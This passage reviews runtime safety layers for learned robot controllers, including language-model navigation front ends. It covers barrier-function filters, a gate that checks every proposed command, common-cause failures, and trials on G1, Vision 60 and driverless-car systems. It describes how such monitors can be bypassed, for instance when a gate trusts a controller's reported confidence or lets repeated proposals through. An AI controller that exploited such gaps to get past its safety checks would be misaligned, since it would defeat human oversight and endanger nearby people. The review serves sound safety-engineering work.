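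Starting at 6.6 m does not leave the CBF filter enough margin for the delay and the sensing error, because the filter gradually uses up this head start. After one second of filtered braking, the vehicle still moves at about 3.4 m/s and has only 0.4 m to spare, while the delay and the sensing error together require about 1.2 m. Engineers therefore have to subtract both allowances from h. The filter then starts at 8.3 m, so a vehicle at 8 m would already be braking lightly.

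The table compares the filters. The last column extends the example of Hess and colleagues with the assumed delay and error.

| Filter | Braking | Starts at, ideal case | Starts at, with delay and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Full force at once | 3.6 m | 5.3 m |
| Control barrier function | Gradual | 6.6 m | 8.3 m |
| Predictive | Close to full force | 3.6–3.9 m | 5.3–5.6 m |

The obstacle in this example is also stationary. A person walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s would cover 2.2 m during the 1.4 seconds of delay and braking, which would raise the switching distance to about 7.5 m. Machinery designers already make this kind of calculation. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes ISO 13855 as tying the position of protective equipment to approach speed and stopping performance.

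### What a filter contributes under the standards

Hess and colleagues relate safety filters to the four-factor risk formula from the standards. A filter lowers P(C|E), the probability that nothing brings a critical event under control. R, the rate of hazardous behaviour, stays the same because the learned controller still drives towards people as often as before. A filter also implements the advice in ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 to monitor AI components and limit them with a non-AI backup.

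According to Hess and colleagues, a filter with a proven safe set reduces P(C|E) to zero only in an ideal case, because this requires complete knowledge of the harmful states and disturbances, as well as exact measurements. In practice, a filter can lower P(C|E) but not eliminate it.

Hazard analysis therefore remains a separate task. The filter protects only against the harmful states that engineers have specified. If nobody lists the edge of the loading dock as a hazard, the filter will let the robot drive over it, even though the proof is correct. Engineers also must define the conditions in which the robot may operate, such as the floor surface on which its brakes reach the assumed deceleration.

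Correct sensing is another separate task. Hess and colleagues assume that the vehicle's state and the harmful states are known exactly. Their braking proof, for example, takes the distance as known, but a sensor has to supply it. If a real sensor misses one person in 10,000, the filter will not brake for that person, so P(C|E) cannot fall below 1 in 10,000 for encounters with people.

Filters may not save as much work as makers hope. Hess and colleagues expect them to reduce testing but say nobody has yet measured how much they save compared with the usual certification process. For complicated machines, proving the safe set could take as much effort as validating the controller itself.

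### When the claim is independent of the learned controller

As long as P(C|E) is above zero, a more dangerous policy still causes more accidents. A maker who wants to replace the policy without a new safety case needs a limit on risk that holds for every possible policy.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) shows when such a limit exists. The paper analyzes a gate that determines which commands are permitted in each cycle. Anything can propose the commands, including a program that has access to the true state of the world and searches for a harmful command the gate will accept. The guarantee depends on three conditions.

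Every command from the learned controller must pass through the gate, and the gate must not relax its checks because of anything the controller reports. For example, a rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence would create a bypass, since a faulty controller can report high confidence all the time.

The set of permitted commands must also be sound as a whole. This means that, apart from a stated small probability, the set contains no unsafe command at all. Testing proposals one at a time is weaker, even if each test is accurate. Suppose a test wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5% of the time, and the policy proposes another command after each rejection. If all the proposals are unsafe and the test errors are independent, the probability of accepting at least one in ten tries is:

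1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If a gate wrongly accepts each unsafe command with 5% probability and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one in 50 tries is 92%. If the errors are not independent, the chance over ten tries can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. This can happen without a malicious policy, because many planners generate several candidates and use the first or best one that passes. A gate that first computes the whole set of permitted commands avoids the problem, because extra tries cannot add an unsafe command to that set.

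Finally, engineers must show at design time that permitted commands always leave the fallback able to take over, and that the fallback then keeps the machine safe. With all three conditions met, Wan and colleagues prove this limit for a period of operation:

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the range the gate calculates from its sensors. Each εₜ is the probability that the gate miscalculates in cycle t, and η is the remaining doubt about the design-time argument. No term describes the learned controller, so the limit stays the same if the maker replaces it, even while the robot is driving.

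A fixed rule, such as comparing the distance with 5.3 m, involves no randomness or sampling, so every εₜ is zero if the rule is correct. The remaining risk then lies in the sensing and the design-time argument. To match the PL d ceiling numerically, Γ and η together would have to stay below one in a million per hour of operation. Engineers must calculate Γ for all measured quantities together, because if a gate uses 13 independent quantities, each with a 95% range, all 13 ranges are correct at once only 51% of the time.

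Γ must also hold for every policy, so if the sensor has a maximum turning speed, as the ADAR One does, the gate itself has to enforce that limit. A failure detector calibrated on runs of one policy has a similar weakness, because its error rate may change with the policy's next version.

The proof covers one gate, and Wan and colleagues say the calculation would have to be redone for several. A mobile robot with an arm, for example, might have one gate for its wheels and another for its joints.

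Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in the primary controller. The proof by Wan and colleagues does not contradict this, because it covers safety and not usefulness. A robot with a terrible policy could brake so often that it gets little done. Such frequent braking can also affect safety if it exceeds the sensor's stated demand rate.

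### The limit under partial observation

No gate can separate two situations that look the same to its sensors. Wan and colleagues turn this into a formula for any pair of situations in which a command is safe in one and unsafe in the other:

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

- ᾱ is the highest probability, in the dangerous situation, that the gate permits an unsafe command.
- β is the highest probability, in the harmless situation, that it refuses the safe command.
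- δ measures how different the sensor data are in the two situations, from 0 for no difference to 1 for data that never overlap.

A laser scanner that has trouble telling a glass door from an open passage might have δ = 0.2. If the robot must be able to drive through open passages 90% of the time, β is 0.1. Then ᾱ is at least 0.7, so the gate can wrongly permit driving into the glass at least 70% of the time. Reducing that rate to one in 1,000 while keeping β at 0.1 would require a δ of at least 0.899. If δ is zero however the robot observes the scene, neither more measurements nor a better algorithm will help.

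The owner can still operate such a robot safely. Covering every glass door with a film that the laser detects removes the dangerous situation before the robot starts. The gate can also permit only commands that are safe in both situations, such as driving up to the doorway but not through it. If no useful command is safe in both, the fallback takes over. Adding an ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass, raises δ itself.

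### What an assessor still has to check

The proofs assume that the monitor, switch and fallback work as designed. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) states that how much a Simplex design contributes to safety depends on what its monitor covers, how fast it switches, what its fallback can do, and how independent these parts are. The paper also lists kinds of evidence the architecture alone does not supply, including an analysis of common causes of failure in sensors, hardware, data and tools.

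Shared sensors are an obvious common cause of failure. If the policy and the monitor both depend on one camera, a dirty lens can make the policy drive at a person and stop the monitor from noticing. The policy may also read the certified scanner's data, but the monitor must not rely on the policy's camera. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains that the aviation standard for runtime assurance requires unverified data to pass a verified check before entering the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend watching for sensor signals that have stopped updating, since an old reading of a clear aisle looks normal.

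If the policy and the monitor share a processor, the policy could also overwrite the monitor's memory or crash the operating system that both need. Sha therefore requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and suggests building the verified controller into a programmable chip, where operating-system faults cannot affect it.

A single power supply may be acceptable if the robot stops safely when the power fails, for instance because springs apply the brakes. An overvoltage is more dangerous because it could disable the monitor and leave the drives running.

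To calculate the switching distance, the assessor has to add up the longest delays of the monitor's sensor, processor, switch and brakes. At 6 m/s, each additional 0.1 seconds lengthens the distance by 0.6 m. The policy's own delay, which is 0.69 seconds per decision for MemVLN, does not count because a separate monitor does not wait for the policy. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for recovery. A proof that the robot will eventually return to safety does not show that it will do so before it reaches a person 2 m ahead. The published aviation standard, ASTM (2021), gives an example of a timing requirement in an appendix.

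The assessor must also check for gaps in coverage. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, every condition in which the unverified controller may operate needs a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can respond. If the warehouse robot's only scanner faces forwards, the policy must not be able to reverse the robot. The maker can add a rear scanner or block reverse motion with another verified function.

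Finally, the monitor, switch and fallback need their own PL or SIL. This is the level the unverified controller would otherwise have needed, as in the aviation standard, so on the warehouse robot the whole chain from the monitor's sensor to the brakes must reach PL d. The chain's hardware failures must be added to the limit that Wan and colleagues calculate, because their proof assumes a working gate.

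This requirement affects the choice of filter. The switching rule needs only a few lines of code, which developers can specify and test completely. Predictive filters rely on optimisation software, and Hess and colleagues list that software's worst-case computing time and reliability as open problems for machines with more complicated motion. A manufacturer can combine the two by using an uncertified predictive filter to slow the robot early and smoothly, and a certified switching rule to stop it if slowing is not enough. The switching rule then has to act less often, and its safety claim does not depend on the predictive filter.

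## How well have safety layers worked on language-guided navigation robots?

A proof about a safe set protects a robot only if its sensors, map and brakes match the proof's assumptions, and trials are needed to find out how closely they do. Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026), in *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, ran such trials on two legged robots that follow instructions, the G1 humanoid and Ghost Robotics' four-legged Vision 60. "Caging" is their name for placing a planner with a built-in safety check between the language model and the robot's legs.

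### How the cage works

One control cycle runs as follows:

1. A language model or navigation policy, the front end, receives the camera image and the instruction and picks a move, either forward by up to 75 cm or a turn of up to 45 degrees.
2. A conventional program converts the move into a target position on a map that the robot builds from its sensor data. If the target is less than 30 cm from an obstacle, the program picks a free spot nearby.
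3. A planner generates 200 random sequences of velocity commands for the next 2.5 seconds and scores them for progress, moderate speed and clearance. It does this ten times, each time sampling around the better sequences from the previous round.
4. Starting with the best score, the planner checks each sequence against a barrier condition and takes the first one that meets the condition at every step.
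5. The robot carries out only the first command of that sequence, and the cycle starts again. If no sequence passes, the planner commands zero velocity.

The barrier condition is a simple relative of the barrier functions in the braking example:

h(next step) ≥ 0.95 × h(now)

Here h is the clearance between the robot and the nearest mapped obstacle. The planner approximates the robot's body by several spheres and applies the condition to each. At a clearance of 1 m, the condition allows h to shrink by at most 5 cm per step. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the approach speed is limited to 1 m/s. At a clearance of 20 cm, the limit is 0.2 m/s.

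Without the barrier condition, the planner still subtracts points for predicted collisions, but fast progress can outweigh the penalty. An optional route planner, jump point search (JPS), finds longer detours around mapped obstacles.

### What the theorem assumes

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that the robot never touches an obstacle if five assumptions hold:

- The robot moves exactly as commanded.
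- The spheres cover the whole robot, and the map shows every obstacle in the right place.
- From every collision-free position, some backup command meets the barrier condition for one more step.
- The controller carries out only commands that have passed the check, or the backup.
- The robot starts clear of obstacles.

The proof is that each step leaves at least 95% of the previous clearance, so a clearance that starts positive never becomes negative. None of the assumptions concerns the front end, so a manufacturer could replace the language model without redoing the proof. The proof also holds when the front end is slow. Shi and colleagues found that remotely hosted models slowed NavHarness's navigation loop, but a cage running on a local computer can keep checking commands while it waits for the next move.

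The backup command is zero velocity. In the theorem's model, the robot stops the moment it receives that command, but a real robot needs time and space to stop. Suppose it walks at 0.8 m/s, reacts after 0.2 seconds and then slows by 2 m/s every second. It needs 0.32 m to stop, so it would hit a box that appeared 0.25 m ahead, even though that position is safe in the model. Obstacles already on the map are less of a problem, because at 0.8 m/s the barrier condition keeps the robot at least 0.8 m away from them.

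Moving obstacles are a more serious problem for the argument. If a person walks towards a stationary robot, the clearance shrinks and zero velocity no longer meets the condition. Kulkarni and colleagues leave moving obstacles for future work, along with errors in the map and in the robot's estimate of its own position.

### Trials that switch only the barrier condition

Three sets of trials compared the same planner with and without the barrier condition. The table gives collision and success rates in per cent. A collision means the robot touched an obstacle or crossed a preset boundary around it, so the collision rates include some near misses. In the 4 m arena, success means finding and approaching the target object, even if the robot hit something on the way.

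| Trial | Runs per setting | Collisions without barrier | Collisions with barrier | Success without barrier | Success with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1, 4 m arena, fixed obstacle, JPS off | 20 | 80 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| G1, 4 m arena, obstacle added during the run, JPS on | 20 | 100 | 0 | 55 | 70 |
| G1, 6 m arena, simple tasks | 75 with complex tasks | 33 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| G1, 6 m arena, complex tasks | 75 with simple tasks | 50 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
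| Vision 60, simple tasks | not given | 67 | 20 | 47 | 73 |
| Vision 60, complex tasks | not given | 91 | 8 | 46 | 54 |

These comparisons are the best evidence for the barrier condition because everything else stayed the same. The drop from 16 collisions in 20 runs to none is too large to be chance. The trials with an added obstacle are particularly useful because the route planner, JPS, was running in both settings, and the robot still collided every time without the barrier condition. JPS can't route around a new obstacle until it appears on the map, and the barrier condition limits the robot's speed while JPS finds another route.

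With the barrier on and JPS off, 12 of the 20 runs avoided collisions but did not reach the object. The most extreme case was Claude, which approached the object in four of five runs without the barrier, two of them collision-free, and in none with it. Five runs are too few to establish a cause, but a local planner that does not pass close to obstacles can get stuck in front of one. Across all four front ends, adding the barrier increased the share of runs that were both successful and collision-free from 15% to 40% with JPS off, and from 0% to 70% with JPS on.

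The Vision 60 used the same barrier condition but still collided. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to thin wires, table edges, narrow poles and the blind spots of an older LiDAR. The planner cannot keep its distance from an object that is missing from the map, so the failure lies in the theorem's assumption about the map, not in its mathematics.

### Sixty runs without a cage and sixty with one

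In a 12 m by 12 m room, Kulkarni and colleagues gave the G1 15 longer instructions. They ran each instruction once with the cage and once without it for each of four front ends: ChatGPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Fable 5 and NaVILA. All 60 runs without the cage ended in a collision, and none of the 60 with it did.

This comparison is weak evidence about the barrier condition because the team also switched off the planner and JPS in the uncaged runs, which left the robot with no program to steer around obstacles. The 60 collisions show that these four front ends cannot be trusted to avoid obstacles on longer routes, but not how often a robot with an ordinary planner would have collided. In the 6 m arena, a robot with such a planner collided in a third to a half of runs.

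The study also doesn't report the task success rate for these 120 runs. Without it, the zero collisions are hard to interpret, because a safety layer that kept the robot still would have produced the same result. The 75% success rate in the smaller arena makes it unlikely that the robot mostly stood still, but it may have done worse on the longer tasks.

### The collision guard in VLN-SAFE

Pham and colleagues tested a simpler safety layer on five of the policies in their VLN-SAFE benchmark. The layer checks every forward step before the simulated robot takes it. It cancels the step if the robot has already been blocked at the same place and heading, or if depth cameras show less than 5 cm of clearance at the end of the step.

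After a veto, the guard looks for the smallest turn, up to 90 degrees either way, that leaves a clear path two steps long ahead. It makes the turn, takes one forward step if that step also passes the check, and returns control to the policy. The guard needs no retraining and no access to the policy's internal scores.

The table shows the results on R2R-CE with sliding switched off. Each cell gives the value without and with the guard.

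| Policy | Success (%) | Success without contact (%) | Collision steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5 → 57.4 | 29.1 → 39.2 | 18.1 → 3.2 |
| ETPNav | 41.5 → 52.2 | 28.3 → 37.9 | 21.1 → 3.0 |
| OmniNav | 31.4 → 60.7 | 16.2 → 27.0 | 18.7 → 7.1 |
| StreamVLN | 27.7 → 50.1 | 22.8 → 29.7 | 201.5 → 6.8 |
| CMA | 12.1 → 24.7 | 9.3 → 12.7 | 299.8 → 6.3 |

The guard removed 62 to 98% of collision steps and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. Both improved because the unguarded policies spent so much time pushing against obstacles. Between 79 and 100% of the extra successes came from episodes where the robot had got stuck without the guard. With sliding enabled, the robot rarely gets stuck, and the guard changed success by at most 0.8 points, but contact-free success still rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

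The fall in collision steps makes the guard look better than it is, because many of the removed steps were repeated pushes against the same obstacle. The number of separate contacts rose for OmniNav, ETPNav and CMA, partly because the guard breaks one long push into several short ones. Many rescued episodes still include the contact that got the robot stuck, so the share of OmniNav's successes with at least one contact rose from 48% to 56%.

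Pham and colleagues then replaced the guard's two checks with a perfect predictor that read the simulator's own map of free floor, but kept the same escape manoeuvre. ETP-R1's success rose to 62.6%, its contact-free success rose to 61.3%, and collision steps fell to 0.24 per episode. The real guard achieved 84% of the possible reduction in collision steps but only 31% of the possible gain in contact-free success. Better sensing would therefore help much more than a better escape manoeuvre. Even without a new sensor, raising the clearance threshold from 5 cm to 10 cm increased contact-free success from 39.2% to 47.0%.

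The guard cannot serve as a safety function because, after three depth vetoes in a row or twelve in an episode, it lets further flagged steps through so that the robot does not get trapped. That is sensible for reaching a goal, but a protective stop must hold the robot for as long as the obstacle is there. Pham and colleagues call the guard a heuristic without a formal guarantee, and they have not tried it on a physical robot.

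### Safety layers that see only through a camera

The cage builds its map from LiDAR, and the VLN-SAFE guard uses depth cameras on all sides. Several teams have tried to rely only on the ordinary colour camera that the policy already uses. Their robots drove mainly towards a set position or a place shown in a photograph, and did not follow spoken or written instructions.

*CARE* (Kim, Sim and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety layer to two learned policies, NoMaD and ViNT. A second neural network estimates depth from the camera image, and a conventional program then turns the planned path away from nearby obstacles, as if they repelled the robot. The program also makes the robot turn on the spot when the new heading is far from the old one. In a 24 m corridor with boxes that neither policy had seen before, the layer eliminated collisions on a LoCoBot with a very wide camera view, but cut them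 by only 50 to 57% on a TurtleBot 4 with a narrower view. The remaining collisions came from poor depth estimates on plain surfaces and from boxes beside the robot, outside the camera's view.

Kim and colleagues also had people step into the LoCoBot's path from the side, from behind and from the front. The robot collided in 55 of 60 trials when it ran the two policies alone, and in none when the safety layer was added. This is the best result with people in any of these studies, but the robot's top speed was 0.2 m/s. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot moving at 1.5 m/s and braking equally hard would have a braking distance about 56 times as long.

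Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, trained a small neural network to imitate a barrier filter. The original filter works in a simulation, where it can read the positions of obstacles and a walking person directly. The network learns to produce the same corrected commands from three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the policy's proposed command. They tested it on a real wheeled robot among walking people, running 90 episodes without the network and 90 with it. With the network, total collisions fell from 51 to 19, collisions with people fell from 29 to 10, and the success rate rose from 41% to 69%.

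In simulation, the original filter avoided all collisions in 91.5% of episodes and the network trained to imitate it did so in 86.1%, compared with 53.0% with no filter. Most of the remaining risk was therefore already present in the original filter, which considers a person only if the camera has just seen them. A barrier proof does not carry over to a network that imitates the barrier, so an assessor would face the same question about the learned filter as about the policy. Yoo and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the three places, in a simulation built from footage of that place.

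Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation*, report that a filter based on estimated depth can bring only a marginal gain because it ignores how uncertain the estimates are. They trained a network to predict a range for the smallest clearance along a planned path. The network uses the last two seconds of images, so it can account for obstacles that have left the view. A planner then weighs this risk against progress in a single score. In tests among cardboard boxes, a wheeled robot using this planner collided in 0 to 7% of runs, compared with 23 to 70% for an earlier planner that used only the latest image. The planner can still choose a dangerous path if that path makes enough progress to outweigh the risk.

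### Training the policy to avoid harm

Constrained training takes a different approach and changes the policy itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, let a simulated robot practise in 150,000 indoor scenes and gave it a reward for finishing the task and a cost for each unsafe event, such as a collision or contact with a hot stove. Training then looks for the policy that solves:

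maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ b

The training program multiplies the cost by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises λ while the average cost is above the limit b and lowers λ when the average cost is below it.

On a task of searching several rooms for an object, a policy trained for safety as well as success had an average unsafe-behavior score of 1.85 per episode (lower is safer), compared with 12.36 for the same kind of policy trained only to succeed. The success rate rose from 82.2% to 86.5%. Averaged over three tasks, the unsafe-behavior score fell by 83.58%. The policy trained for safety also stayed fairly safe when it could not complete its task, with an average score of 2.20 instead of 71.68.

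Zhang and colleagues allowed the remaining cost by setting the limit at 20% of the ordinary policy's cost, or about 2.3 per episode. A policy that has a couple of unsafe events in every episode therefore meets the constraint. Lowering the limit to 10% reduced the cost further but slightly hurt success. The limit applies to an average over training scenes, and the cost rose to 3.21 when they changed colours, lighting and materials together. Their only test on a real robot was a demonstration of picking up an object, not navigation.

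*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) retested SafeVLA's method in simulation and counted an episode as a success only if it contained no unsafe event. The method succeeded in 59% of 200 navigation episodes. With a different policy and a simulated TurtleBot 4 in a cluttered room, it succeeded in 34%.

Their own method trains an extra network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid harm from its current state. In states where it can, they train the policy only to do the task, and in all others only to get back to safety. This raised the two success rates to 68% and 54%, but unsafe events still occurred, with average costs of 1.44 and 6.90. The extra network is used only in training, so nothing checks the policy's commands when it runs on the robot.

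*VLSA* (2025) objects to SafeVLA mainly because training turns safety into a preference and leaves no mechanism that enforces a boundary while the robot moves. It proposes a filter instead. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) give some indication of how much a filter can help. In *VLPSA*, adding a barrier filter to a policy for robot arms raised the rate of collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2% without retraining.

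A filter can also reduce success more than training does. The learned barrier filter in Tayal and Nambi's navigation test had the lowest cost of all, 1.22, but completed only 24% of episodes safely. Training and filtering can work together, since the filter has to intervene less often when the policy rarely heads for obstacles. But only an independent filter supports a safety claim that still holds after the policy is retrained.

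### The results side by side

The table lists the runs with each safety measure in place. "Cost" is the average number of unsafe events per episode, weighted by severity in some tests.

| Safety measure | Platform | Runs | Remaining collisions | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage, Kulkarni and colleagues | G1, 12 m room | 60 | 0 | not given |
| Same cage | G1, 4 m and 6 m arenas | 115 | 0 | 40–75% |
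| Same cage | Vision 60, indoors and outdoors | not given | 8–20% of runs | 54–73% |
| Guard, Pham and colleagues | Simulation, R2R-CE without sliding | 1,839 per policy | 3.0–7.1 steps per episode | 25–61% |
| Estimated depth, Kim and colleagues | Three wheeled robots, boxes | 60 | 0–0.3 per run | 50–100% |
| Same layer | LoCoBot, people stepping in | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Learned filter, Yoo and colleagues | Wheeled robot, people walking | 90 | 19 runs | 69% |
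| Learned risk estimate, Sharma and colleagues | Wheeled robot, boxes | 90 | 3 runs | not given |
| SafeVLA, tested by Tayal and Nambi | Simulation, household navigation | 200 | cost 1.82 | 59%, no unsafe event |
| ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi | Simulation, household navigation | 200 | cost 1.44 | 68%, no unsafe event |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the robots moved at different speeds through different amounts of clutter. In all of them, the remaining collisions came mostly from obstacles that the safety layer did not detect, and rarely from the calculation that selects a safe command. The undetected obstacles were wires and table edges for the Vision 60, boundaries that the depth cameras missed in VLN-SAFE, and boxes beside the TurtleBot.

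### From collisions per run to failures per hour

With no collisions in sixty runs, we can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 5% per run. Pooling all 175 G1 runs with the barrier condition lowers that limit to about 1.7%, but this generously assumes that every run was equally risky.

A comparison with PL d needs a run length, which Kulkarni and colleagues do not give. If each run lasted two minutes, the 60 runs would total two hours, and the 3/T rule would give an upper limit of 1.5 collisions per hour, which is 1.5 million times the PL d ceiling. Using all 175 runs would lower the limit to about 0.5 per hour. To match the ceiling by testing alone, the robot would need 90 million two-minute runs without a collision.

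These limits reflect how little testing there has been, so the cage's true collision rate on the G1 may be far lower. The Vision 60 figures are stronger evidence of a shortfall because they are observed rates. With two-minute runs, a collision rate of 8% per run is 2.4 collisions an hour, and 20% is six an hour. Even if only one in 1,000 of these collisions were dangerous, the rate of dangerous collisions would still be thousands of times above the ceiling.

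The cage could reach PL d by the usual route only if the hardware calculation and the software process covered the mapping program and the planner, which run together on a graphics processor. The cage would also need a LiDAR that detects table edges and wires.

It would be easier to leave the cage uncertified and put a certified protective stop underneath it, but the maker would have to tune the two to each other. The barrier condition allows the G1 to creep to within a few centimetres of a table, whereas a scanner with a fixed 1.2 m protective field would stop the robot long before that, and at every doorway. The maker would have to either use shorter fields at low speed, selected by a certified speed measurement, or make the cage keep the robot further from obstacles, which would prevent it from entering narrow spaces.

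## How well have verified fallbacks worked on vehicles, aircraft and other robots?

The Vision 60 kept hitting wires and table edges that were missing from its map. If engineers work out a detector's limits in advance, they at least know which obstacles it can miss. Researchers have done this for driverless cars. Other teams have tested verified fallbacks on a delivery robot and on fighter aircraft.

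### A laser detector with a proven range

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with official reports on four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three, the car did not detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, the software changed its classification of a pedestrian and ignored the person as a result. The design therefore protects against one fault, a learned driving system's failure to detect that an obstacle exists.

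The car runs two sets of software. One is Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, which uses neural networks for ordinary driving. The other is a safety layer, which finds obstacles in LiDAR data with a conventional program called Depth Clustering. The safety layer brakes if it finds an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping and that Apollo has not detected.

The safety layer needs only the distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross, so it doesn't have to identify the obstacle. Underestimating the distance causes early braking but no collision, so engineers need a strict limit only on overestimates.

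A LiDAR of this type has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle. For each direction, the program works as follows:

1. It starts with the lowest beam, which must hit the ground.
2. Moving upwards, it calculates the slope between each point and the one below. The slope is about 0° along a flat road and 90° up the back of a car.
3. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, it marks that point and every point above it as an obstacle.

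When two neighbouring beams hit a vertical surface, the slope changes from 0° on the road to some angle α at the first beam, and then to 90° at the second. At least one of these changes must be 45° or more, far above the threshold, so the program always detects such a surface.

The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle must be taller to catch two of them. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a detectability condition:

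y ≥ kx + b

y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the LiDAR and its mounting height. The same team introduced the condition in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), and *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts it to air taxis.

The guarantee holds only if every beam that meets a solid surface returns a readable echo, which glass, mirrors and very dark materials can prevent. The team's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The lowest beam must also reach the ground in front of the obstacle. That beam lands 6.7 m away on the Waymo cars whose data the team used, so other sensors have to cover anything closer.

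The proof extends to obstacles that start above the ground, but it doesn't fully solve the warehouse robot's problem with tables, because a thin tabletop can fit between two LiDAR beams. The LiDAR in the team's simulation has 32 beams across about 41 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 12 cm apart at a distance of 5 m, and the LiDAR could miss a tabletop 3 cm thick. An engineer can use the condition to calculate which tables the robot might miss and choose a denser LiDAR.

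### From detection range to speed limit

A car is safe from an undetected stationary obstacle only if it can stop within the range at which the safety layer is certain to find it. Solving the usual stopping-distance formula for speed gives:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration, L is the delay before braking and D is the distance available for stopping. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues obtained a limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h.

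That speed implies a D of about 21 m, although the LiDAR's range is 100 m. D is shorter because the obstacle is the back of a saloon car, 0.75 m high, and the detectability condition guarantees that two beams will hit it only at short range.

The assumed delay is optimistic. In the team's measurements, the slowest detection took 38 milliseconds and the slowest follow-up check took 10. Using the combined 48 milliseconds lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s. With the warehouse robot's total reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the limit would fall to 15.7 m/s.

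The team first tested the detector on recordings from Waymo's driverless cars. In 16 clear-weather scenes, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 detections, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no missed obstacles. In 153 of those cases they judged that the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in the other ten the program had split one vehicle into pieces.

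The 7,565 obstacles are not independent, because a recording shows the same vehicle in many successive frames. All ten split detections, for example, came from one vehicle. The results would support a miss rate below about one in 2,500 only if the obstacles were independent.

The second test simulated 2,400 runs in which the car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 m away. In a third of the runs, the researchers deleted the vehicle from the learned stack's detections. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first instant, so the safety layer did as well as braking allows. Above the limit, the car with the safety layer collided more often than the one that braked from the first instant.

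The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away. By design, the safety layer also releases the brakes once the learned stack detects an obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer on the road. Hitting the deer may be better than colliding with other traffic, and the safety layer cannot judge which is worse.

This exception breaks Wan and colleagues' rule that a gate must not relax its checks based on anything the learned controller reports. If a learned stack detected a person and drove on anyway, the gate would not intervene. A warehouse robot can nearly always stop safely, so its maker has no reason to copy the exception.

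### Letting the safety layer use a learned output

The original safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may brake needlessly for a car parked beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by giving the safety layer the lane boundaries that the learned stack detects. The layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further to the side.

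Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on an unverified one. The researchers prove that an exception is possible for some outputs, depending on how they relate to the learned obstacle detector:

- If the obstacle detector depends on an output, the safety layer must not use it, because one fault could then corrupt both the detector and the check on it.
- If an output depends on the obstacle detector, using it would create a feedback loop, which the proof does not cover.
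- If neither depends on the other, the safety layer may use the output.

Lane detection falls into the last group. When only the obstacle detector fails, the guarantee is the same as before. When lane detection fails too, neither design guarantees safety, but an accident is more likely with the newer one. Suppose a lane fault causes an accident 10% of the time, an unprotected missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer 50% of the time. With both faults present, the probability of an accident is 10% for the older design, 32.5% for the newer one and 55% with no safety layer.

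The most important question is how often the two faults occur together. In the tests, both outputs came from a single end-to-end network, TransFuser++, using the same camera and LiDAR data. A confusing scene could therefore corrupt both at once, even though neither output feeds into the other. Bansal and colleagues compare lane detection to the brakes, since a car needs both to work whether or not the safety layer uses them. But the developer of a lane-detecting network has much weaker evidence that it will work than a brake manufacturer, who can provide a failure rate and a test procedure.

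The team compared the designs in CARLA, a driving simulator, running each design ten times for each obstacle position. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned stack alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
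| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The newer design avoided most of the needless stops. With both designs, completed routes were about 45% slower than with the unprotected stack, partly because that stack drove faster than the proven speed limit. The tests were in clear daylight without other traffic. Ten collision-free runs would be consistent with a collision rate as high as 26%, so the case for safety depends on the proof rather than on these runs.

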